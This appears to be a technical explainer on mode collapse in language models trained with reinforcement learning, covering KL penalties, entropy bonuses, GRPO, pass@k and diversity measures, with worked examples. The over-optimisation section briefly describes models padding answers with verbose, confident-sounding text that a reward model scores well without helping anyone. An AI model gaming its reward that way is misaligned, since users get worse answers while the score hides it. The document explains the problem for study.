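# Why optimising a single objective narrows a model's solutions, and whether multiple objectives prevent it

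## What collapse means and how it is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer even though other, equally good answers exist. Researchers first described it in image generators in the 2010s and now study it largely in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can usually meet a request in many acceptable ways, but after training for a higher score it often gives nearly the same answer every time. This does no harm to a person who asks once and wants one correct answer, but a programmer who generates fifty candidate programs and tests them all loses much of the benefit if they are near copies.

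### Basic terms

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities computed for its tokens. A policy, written π(y|x), is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs y for a given input x. A mode is a group of similar outputs that holds much of the probability or earns a high score.

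An objective is the quantity that training tries to maximise, usually the average score, or reward, given to the outputs of the policy (the model being trained). Modern models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient training calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the objective, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the policy gradient, the version used for language models. The model generates outputs, a scorer rates them, and the update makes an output more probable if its rating was above a baseline and less probable if it was below.

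Reward training starts from a model that can already write. The model as it stood before reward training is the reference model, π_ref, and developers often penalise the new policy for drifting away from it. The objective then becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far a distribution P has moved from another distribution Q. It is the sum, over all outputs y, of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero when the two are identical and large when P puts much probability on outputs that are rare under Q. The weight of the KL penalty is β, so a small β makes reward count for more relative to the penalty.

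Entropy measures how widely a single distribution spreads its probability. It equals minus the sum of P(y) × log P(y). A reference model that gives each of four answers a quarter of the time has an entropy of 2 bits. If the trained model always gives the first answer, its entropy is 0 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 2 bits.

Rewards commonly come from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences. The reward model's score then substitutes for human judgement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code, and typically returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Lambert notes that many developers switch off the KL penalty in RLVR.

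Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to turn either kind of reward into updates. The model writes a group of answers to one question. Each answer's rating is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, its rating is about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four are correct, every difference from the average is zero, so the rewards produce no update, whether the answers are copies of one solution or four different ones.

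### Three failures under one name

Writers use "collapse" loosely for at least three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Mode collapse, in the strict sense, is a loss of variety among equally good outputs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on graph-colouring puzzles with a variant of GRPO. The model became more accurate during training, but on a puzzle with six valid solutions, its correct outputs concentrated on a single colouring. Mode collapse can therefore occur with nothing else going wrong, since the user asked only for a valid colouring and the model now finds one more reliably.

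Loss of coverage means that the model can no longer solve some problems it used to solve occasionally when given many attempts. For example, the old model might find the one right answer to a sum once in ten tries, while the new model never finds it. This is not mode collapse in the strict sense, because there was no variety among right answers to lose. Performance on the real goal may not have fallen overall either, because accuracy on other problems may have risen by more.

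Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the measured score, called the proxy reward, after performance on the real goal has started to fall. Lambert gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well with a reward model without helping anyone. This need not reduce diversity, because a model could pad all its answers this way while varying their content as much as before and still reaching every solution it reached before. Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model still earns a high proxy reward on new examples.

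These failures often occur together, because training pushes a policy to repeat a way of scoring well once it has found one. But measured diversity can fall without the answers getting worse, and accuracy can rise while the model's range narrows.

### Where the term comes from

The term "mode collapse" became common with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for generating images and other data. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers z into an image x. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real, meaning that it comes from the training data. During training, the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real.

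*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained for too long without updates to the discriminator maps too many values of its input z to the same output x and loses the diversity of the data. Total collapse turned out to be unusual. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), partial collapse is the common form, in which many images share colours or textures, or show the same dog from several angles.

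The cause of collapse is the order in which the two networks are optimised. If the discriminator adapted fully to every candidate generator, a generator that left out part of the data would always score worse. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that when the discriminator is held fixed instead, an optimal generator maps every input z to the single image that the discriminator rates highest. Ordinary GAN training alternates small steps for each network and favours neither order. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* rejects the common explanation that collapse comes from the particular divergence between distributions that the original GAN objective minimises, because GANs built on a different divergence also collapsed, and because generators often settled on fewer modes than minimising the original divergence would favour.

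The discriminator reacts to collapse but cannot correct it. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) explains that once the generator always emits one point, the discriminator starts to rate that point as fake. The resulting gradient moves all the identical outputs in the same direction, so they never separate, and the single point keeps moving around the space indefinitely. *Synthesis of Realistic ECG using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a study of artificial heart traces, attributes the problem to the discriminator processing each output independently, which leaves it with no information about how much the outputs differ.

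Minibatch discrimination, proposed in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, addresses this problem by giving the discriminator several examples together. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes the computation. An intermediate layer of the discriminator turns each example into a list of features, which a further multiplication turns into a small matrix. For every pair of examples, the method computes exp(−d), where d is the distance between corresponding rows of their matrices. This value is near 1 for near-identical examples and near 0 for very different ones. The sums of these values for each example go into the next layer along with its own features. The discriminator still labels each example real or fake, but it can now use how closely the example resembles the others in the minibatch.

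*PacGAN* (2017) does the same thing more simply. Its discriminator receives a pack of several samples, all real or all generated, and judges the pack as a whole. This penalises collapse because missing variety is easier to detect in a pack than in a single sample. Suppose real photographs show cats and dogs equally often, and a generator produces flawless dogs but no cats. One dog photograph is weak evidence against the generator, since half the real photographs show dogs. In packs of two, both photographs show dogs in a quarter of real packs but in every generated pack. In packs of five, all the photographs show dogs in only one in 32 real packs, but still in every generated pack. *PacGAN* proves a general connection between packing and penalising collapse, using results from statistical hypothesis testing, and reports significant improvements on benchmark datasets.

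Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when each model in a series is trained on the previous model's outputs. It differs from mode collapse, which needs only one model and one training run. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), a mathematical study of image-generating models, describes both. A single trained model produces a distribution that differs from its training data in a way that resembles mode collapse, and reusing that biased output as training data makes each later generation more biased.

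### Why a score for one output cannot reveal collapse

The problem seen in GANs also applies to any training in which a scorer rates outputs one at a time, including ordinary RLHF and RLVR. Let s(y) be a score that depends only on the output y. The average score of a policy π is the sum of π(y) × s(y) over all outputs. If four answers each score 1, a policy that gives each a quarter of the time and a policy that always gives the first answer both average 1. Drawing more samples doesn't distinguish the two policies, because each sample enters the average separately. The chance that two draws differ does distinguish them, because it depends on both outputs. It is 3/4 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

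Entropy is no exception, even though one can estimate it by averaging −log π(y) over single outputs. Each output's −log π(y) depends on the policy as well as the text, since another model would assign the same sentence a different probability.

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared seven leading commercial and open models with much smaller ones on problems that have many solutions. The leading models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly on the three easier levels, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time on average. The most varied model with under two billion parameters gave different correct answers 57% of the time, although it answered only 27% of its questions correctly. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a case from another researcher's study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity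 fell 6.5-fold. This evidence is second-hand and is at most an illustration.

### Measures of variety

Entropy is easy to compute during training, usually as an average over next-token choices. But it measures variety in wording rather than in ideas, so four phrasings of one idea can have the same entropy as four different ideas. It also rises when a model spreads its probability over wrong answers. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities, which an outside tester of a commercial model may not have.

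Self-BLEU measures repetition using only the output texts. It is based on BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each output, using the other outputs as references, and averages the results, so a high value means repetitive output. However, outputs that repeat the same idea in different words can still score low. d'Aliberti and colleagues make this criticism of token-level measures in general, which can count a superficial rewording as a new solution.

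Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meaning of texts rather than their wording. A separate network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The tester then averages the similarity over pairs of texts. This score depends on which texts the network represents as similar. Two proofs of one theorem may use quite different methods and still have similar embeddings because they share a topic and a vocabulary. Some researchers instead use a language model to judge whether two outputs really differ, which adds computation for every output and makes the result depend on how accurate that model's judgments are.

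The most direct measure of collapse is the number of distinct solutions, but counting them requires a rule for what makes two solutions distinct. ModeBench, a set of test problems by d'Aliberti and colleagues, uses a program that returns either "failure" or the identity of the solution. Distinct solutions are different valid colourings in graph colouring, and different routes to the same number in an arithmetic game. The count depends on the rule chosen, and nobody has such a rule for essays or advice.

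A plain count of distinct solutions also mixes variety with accuracy. Suppose a puzzle has four solutions. Model A is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over the four. Model B is always right but gives one solution 91% of the time and each of the others 3%. In eight attempts, A finds 1.35 distinct solutions on average and B finds 1.65, so B looks more varied. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore propose pairwise correct-mode diversity, the probability that two correct answers are different solutions. If q is the share of correct answers that fall on a given solution, the measure is 1 minus the sum of q² over all solutions. A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.17. Because the measure ignores failed attempts, it is undefined for a problem the model never solves and so cannot detect lost coverage.

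### pass@k

Pass@k measures coverage, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Testers do not know p. They draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average for any k above 1. The standard estimator avoids this:

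pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of all groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Because the n answers are independent, each group is a valid sample of k attempts, so the average over all groups is unbiased. With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, the estimator gives 0.50, while the naive substitution gives 0.41.

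An example with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. The base model solves each problem with probability 0.1. The tuned model solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. The table gives the average over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

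The tuned model is more than four times as accurate on a first attempt, so a leaderboard that reports only first attempts would show a large improvement. But its score can never rise above 0.50, because more attempts don't help on problems it has no chance of solving, and the base model is ahead from seven attempts onwards.

Pass@k has the opposite flaw to pairwise diversity, because it doesn't distinguish between correct answers. A model that has stopped producing five of six valid colourings can still have a perfect pass@k. Lucky guesses also inflate the score at large k. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 0.99.

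## What a perfectly optimised objective asks for

A policy can be narrow because training was faulty or because a narrow policy maximises the objective. To tell these cases apart, researchers work out the policy that perfect optimisation would produce, given unlimited computing power and a model able to represent any distribution. This policy is the target distribution. If it is narrow, a better training algorithm only produces the narrow policy more reliably.

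### Expected reward without a penalty

If the objective is only to maximise average reward, and one output scores higher than all the others, the only optimal policy gives that output every time, because moving any probability elsewhere lowers the average. This is true however small the lead is. If the best essay scores 0.901, the optimal policy never produces an equally fluent one that scores 0.900.

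In RLVR, all correct answers usually tie for the highest score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies then maximise the objective, including every mixture of correct answers and a policy that always gives the same one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. This is right when rewards are unequal, but when they tie, a narrow policy is only one of many optima, so any drift towards a single correct answer must come from the training process.

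### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty removes the tie. Written out in full, the penalised objective is

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where R(y) is the reward and both sums run over all outputs. The probabilities must also add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation, which handles this condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

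R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The target probability of each output is its reference probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/β), then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as an update of beliefs, in which the reference model is the starting belief and the reward acts as evidence.

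*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the objective for any policy π equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the target distribution. Since log Z does not depend on π, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the target. Training with a KL penalty therefore pushes the policy towards one particular distribution, and how varied that distribution is depends on the reward, the reference model and β.

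### Small reward gaps become large probability ratios

Z cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to show that a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 0.1 apart. At β = 1, the better answer is only 1.1 times as likely as the other in the target. At β = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and at β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, it is more than 10⁴³ times as likely. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows for image generators that a unique best output takes all the probability as β approaches zero.

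This matters most when a reward model supplies the score. Its scores are continuous, so two equally good essays rarely tie, and a gap caused only by noise in the reward model has the same effect as a real difference in quality.

Raising β preserves variety, but it also preserves whatever else the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a policy over 100 possible outputs. One group of good outputs has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 0.017 per output. A better group has a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of about 0.003 per output. According to the formula, outputs from the two groups are equally likely when β is about 0.13. In the simulation, the better outputs became the more likely ones between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, which matches the formula. By the same formula, a lower-reward output is four times as likely as a better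 one at β = 0.5, while at β = 0.01 the better one is about ten billion times as likely. A developer normally chooses one β for a whole training run, but reward gaps and reference probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, so a value that balances two answers to one question can eliminate a good answer to another.

An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy directly for spreading its probability, gives a target with the same exponential form. With a bonus of weight η and no KL penalty, the target is proportional to exp(R(y)/η). If a developer uses both terms, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target is proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power β/(β + η), times exp(R(y)/(β + η)). The bonus thus flattens the reference model's preferences, including its preference for sensible text over nonsense. If β equals η, two equally rewarded answers whose probabilities differ by a factor of 100 in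 the reference model differ by a factor of 10 in the target.

### Equal rewards keep the reference model's proportions

The other consequence is that two answers with the same reward have the same probability ratio in the target as in the reference model, whatever β is, because the exponential factor is then 1. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove the same result for a choice among several equally good options and one bad one. For any positive β, if training converges, the good options keep their initial proportions.

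Suppose a reference model solves a problem by a common method 9.9% of the time, by a rare method 0.1% of the time, and fails the other 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for either method and a small β, the target uses the common method 99% of the time and the rare one 1%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by construction, because the objective never favours the rare method, however small β is.

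However, this imbalance in the target comes from the reference model. Pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two correct answers differ, is about 0.02 in both, and the rare method has become ten times as likely. In general, a binary reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below 1, so the exact optimum cannot have a lower pass@k than the reference model on any problem. If training with a binary reward and a KL penalty makes correct answers less varied, or makes the model fail problems it could once solve, the target distribution is not the cause. This holds only when all correct answers get exactly the same reward. A bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting would break the tie, and at β = 0.001 it would make the tidier of two otherwise equal answers 22,000 times as likely as the other.

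GX-Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They asked it for a random number that was either 1 or 2 and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it already gave more often before training. This only partly fits the theory, because equal rewards should have left 2 with its original share. Unless the original model hardly ever answered 2, the training process narrowed the policy further than the objective required.

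An objective can have a varied optimum if its rewards are chosen suitably. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives an example with two separate modes, where the reward is positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The optimum then reproduces the desired two-mode mixture exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same principle in their remedy, MARA, which raises the reward of good outputs that are rare in the reference model.

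### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For a policy π and a distribution P it should match, KL(π ‖ P) is the reverse KL and KL(P ‖ π) is the forward KL. Reverse KL is high when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under P, and forward KL is high when it seldom produces outputs that are common under P. As Lambert explains, reverse KL therefore tends to encourage mode seeking, where the policy concentrates on one mode and leaves out the rest, while forward KL tends to encourage mode covering.

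Textbooks illustrate the difference between reverse and forward KL by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one hump (mode seeking), while minimising forward KL stretches it across both humps and the gap between them. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* blames collapse on this direction, arguing that mode seeking reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds.

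GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the contrast does not carry over to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The textbook result depends on fitting a bell curve, which cannot form two humps. When they repeated the fit with a distribution that had a separate probability for each point, both directions recovered both humps. Either divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so perfectly optimising either one gives the same result if the model is flexible enough.

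Moreover, the penalty in reinforcement learning measures the distance to the reference model, while the contrast concerns the distance to the target. Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) changes the target itself. Provided that the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-scoring outputs, the new optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed distribution. The usual expectation of mode covering therefore has no firm basis here.

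Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator in this formula, so they again keep the reference model's proportions. The direction matters when rewards are unequal. For two answers that are equally likely in the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the table shows the lower-reward answer's share of the target under each formula.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
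| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

The forward penalty replaces an exponential decline with a much gentler one. This qualifies GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. But the forward penalty still concentrates the target as β falls, and it cannot correct an imbalance among equally rewarded answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a theoretical study of collapse in RLVR, also concludes that both directions of KL fail. It attributes the forward penalty's failure to large rewards outweighing it.

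The extra spread is not always useful either. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse KL penalty worked better than the forward KL penalty when training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for mathematical reasoning. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed.

Some methods minimise a true forward KL from a chosen target to the policy. This amounts to ordinary supervised training on samples from the target, but those samples are hard to obtain. *Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates this method with a target built from each group of sampled answers. Evidence that this preserves variety would not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who criticise a forward-KL penalty towards the reference model.

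### When the model cannot represent the target

The argument that direction does not matter assumes that the model is flexible enough to match its target, and Dymetman argues that language models often are not. With a binary reward, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is the reference model with its incorrect outputs removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. This is the ideal result because it is always correct and keeps the original spread of correct answers. But a language model generates one token at a time, so to match the filtered model it would have to adjust every early choice according to how many correct continuations remain. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that no standard language model can do this for some reference models and simple checkers.

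Training then has to settle for a policy that the model can represent. For two policies π and π′, the difference in the objective is

(accuracy of π′ − accuracy of π) − β × (KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref))

As β shrinks, the accuracy term dominates. Dymetman compares two policies on a toy problem with three correct outputs and two incorrect ones. One policy is 93% accurate and keeps the filtered model's spread over the correct outputs. The other is 98% accurate but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Below a β of about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, although the first is much closer to the ideal. Memorising one correct output is also easy for a language model, because the model only has to make one token likely at each step. Dymetman concludes that a low β pushes training towards nearly deterministic policies when training cannot reach the filtered model,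 but presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

Dymetman illustrated the prediction with a small experiment. The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The reference model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. Dymetman trained it with exact gradients at several values of β. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a bigram model can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, and at β = 0.01, 99.6%. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences, which the trained policy rarely produces.

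The limits of the bigram model explain only part of this collapse. A bigram model that is always correct can produce at most three different sequences, so some loss of variety is unavoidable at low β. But it can represent a mixture of 000, 111 and 222 as well as it can represent 000 alone. Both are always correct, and a mixture in the reference model's proportions has a smaller KL divergence from the reference model, so its objective is higher at every positive β. The final narrowing to one sequence must therefore be a failure of the gradient ascent to find the best bigram policy. Dymetman reports that a model that conditions on both previous tokens also collapsed at low β, even though it can represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

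### What a KL penalty preserves, and what it costs

If β is above zero and the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, because exp(R(y)/β) is never zero. This might suggest that a KL penalty makes collapse impossible, which would contradict these arguments.

A positive β rules out a policy with all its probability on one output, but it does not guarantee that the other outputs appear in practice. Suppose two answers have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.01, the lower-reward answer appears about once in 22,000 samples, so a set of 64 samples has a 0.3% chance of including it. At β = 0.001, no feasible number of samples would produce it.

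A KL penalty preserves useful variety when the reference model already produces varied good answers and the penalty's weight, β, is large compared with the reward gaps between those answers. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on route finding in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a very small language model to write paths between points in a 100-node network and rewarded any valid path. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its variety kept falling until it gave only one path for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs declined as variety disappeared. With the penalty, the model kept producing many different valid paths, but its training accuracy stayed lower. Raising β increased variety and reduced accuracy further.

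The drawback arises because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's mistakes as well as its variety. Wang and colleagues point out that if the reference model rarely chooses a valid next step, the penalty keeps that step from disappearing but also from becoming common. They conclude that the penalty helps when the reference model is reasonably capable but can hinder learning when that model is weak.

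For a binary reward, Dymetman gives a formula for the accuracy of the exact optimum. If the reference model is correct with probability A, the optimum is correct with probability

A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β))

At β = 0.1, the target accuracy is above 99.9% on a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, but only about 2% on one that it solves once in a million attempts. A moderate penalty therefore barely lowers accuracy on problems within the reference model's range, but it prevents most of the possible gain on very hard ones. Lowering β recovers accuracy on the hard problems, but it also increases the effect of small differences in reward among good answers.

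Research on protein design shows that a KL penalty may not be enough to preserve diversity when rewards vary continuously. In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to propose amino-acid sequences that fold into a given shape, with rewards for predicted shape and stability. Their basic objective included a KL penalty, but the models still converged on a narrow set of high-scoring sequences. The researchers therefore added a separate term to reward diversity.

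## How gradient updates narrow a model during training

When several correct answers tie for the highest reward, training often still settles on one of them. This happens partly because the gradient update raises the probability of an answer the model already produces often more than that of an equally good answer it produces rarely. Random sampling and the clipping rules in common training algorithms can add to this effect.

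### The gradient for a choice among answers

Suppose a model chooses among a few complete answers, and each answer i has an adjustable number called a logit, z_i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Raising z_i by a small amount raises log p_i at the rate 1 − p_i and lowers the log probability of every other answer at the rate p_i. The average reward is J = Σ p_k r_k, where r_k is the reward for answer k. Its gradient is therefore

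∂J/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − J)

The difference r_i − J is the advantage, a_i. The factor p_i appears because the model produces answer i with frequency p_i, so a common answer contributes to more updates than a rare one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses this gradient to track the balance between two answers. The denominator of the softmax cancels in a ratio, so log(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j. With very small steps, known as gradient flow, the ratio changes at the rate

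d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If both answers are correct, they have the same positive advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes (p_i − p_j)a. The more likely answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, even though their rewards are equal.

### A worked example

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, a wrong answer has probability 0.6, and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The expected reward J is then 0.4. The gradient for each answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and J: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common correct answer, 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one, and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for the wrong one. After one step of size 1, accuracy rises from 0.40 to about 0.50, and the ratio of the common correct answer's probability to the rare one's rises from 3:1 to about 3.4:1.

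Two quantities stay constant under gradient flow, so the rest of the path can be calculated exactly. The first is the sum of the logits, because the three gradients always add up to zero. The second is the difference between exp(−z₁) and exp(−z₂), which fall at the same rate because multiplying exp(−z_i) by p_i cancels the answer's own logit. These two constants and a chosen accuracy determine all three probabilities.

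| Accuracy | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Ratio | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3:1 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8:1 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24:1 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74:1 | 0.03 |

The rare answer's probability first rises to about 0.125 as the wrong answer loses probability, then starts to fall when accuracy is near 0.7. However long training continues, the rare answer's logit rises by no more than 0.41 in total, while the common answer's logit rises without limit. The rare answer therefore eventually loses probability even though every update raises its logit.

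A real language model computes logits for the next token, not for each complete answer as in the example. All answers share the parameters that produce these logits, so an update for one answer also changes the probabilities of others. The example shows the direction in which updates change the probabilities, but the exact ratios would differ in practice.

### How fast the ratio grows

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the ratio between answers grows exponentially because the leading answer gets a larger update, which increases its lead and makes its next update larger still. This argument leaves out the fact that the advantage of a correct answer, 1 − J, approaches zero as accuracy, and with it J, approaches 1. In the worked example, the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time, so tripling the ratio takes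 about nine times as much training.

With very large groups, GRPO divides all three gradients by the same number, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the ratio is still 24:1 when accuracy reaches 0.99. The standard deviation shrinks as accuracy rises, so the division makes late updates larger. The ratio then grows roughly in proportion to training time, which is faster than without the division but still not exponential.

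The paper's abstract also states that the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. This is true of the natural policy gradient, which moves each logit by a_i without the factor p_i, but not of the plain gradient. Under the natural policy gradient, the ratio between a better and a worse answer grows exponentially, but two equally good answers that start at 3:1 stay at 3:1. Under the plain gradient, the probabilities of equally good answers diverge, but slowly rather than exponentially.

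### Whether penalties and bonuses stop it

The paper also claims that its equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected reward. That condition matters, because adding either term changes the objective. With a KL penalty, the same derivation applies if r_i is replaced by

r_i − β log(p_i/π_ref(i))

This effective reward falls as an answer becomes more common than it was in the reference model, so the ratio of the two correct answers eventually returns to the optimum's 3:1. The ratio can first rise above 3:1, because the plain gradient dominates while accuracy is low. The correction towards 3:1 is proportional to β, so a run with a small β may finish long before the ratio returns to 3:1.

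With an entropy bonus instead, the ratio would eventually fall to 1:1. The claim in the paper's discussion, that such terms oppose and soften collapse, is more moderate than the paper's theorem.

Its experiments show that an entropy bonus can be too weak in practice. In one, a policy moved through a grid towards two endpoints, A and B, which had the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to A and seven to B. Trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy reached both endpoints early on, but by the end of training nearly 100% of its samples went to A. A bonus on the entropy of whole paths would favour an even spread over the 42 paths, which would send about 17% of samples to B. The bonus therefore explains some of the preference for A, but not why B nearly disappeared. The researchers' remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs.

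Tests on a language model show that a bonus adjusted during training can keep entropy up. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using GRPO. Their bonus switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training, and its weight increased for as long as entropy stayed below that level. The trained model had an average token entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO.

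The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on how it enters the calculation. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage and blocks the gradient through that term, so the term changes how strongly an update reinforces a sampled token but does not directly push entropy up. When Jin and colleagues tested this method, entropy fell to 0.017, slightly lower than with no entropy term.

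### Drift from random sampling

The equations so far describe the average update. Real training estimates this average from a limited number of sampled answers, and the sampling error can make one answer more likely than another even when both start with the same probability.

If a model gives two correct answers a probability of 0.2 each and a wrong answer 0.6, the exact gradient treats the two correct answers identically. But if a training step of size 1 uses a single sample, and that sample is the first correct answer, the ratio between the two correct answers' probabilities changes from 1:1 to 1.8:1. The second answer was just as likely to be sampled, so the average change in the log ratio is zero. An individual run still moves toward one answer or the other, and once an answer is ahead, the plain gradient tends to increase its lead.

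Sampling also makes it harder for an answer to recover from a low probability. An answer with probability 0.01 is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples. In those groups it receives no positive update, and each reward for another correct answer lowers its probability.

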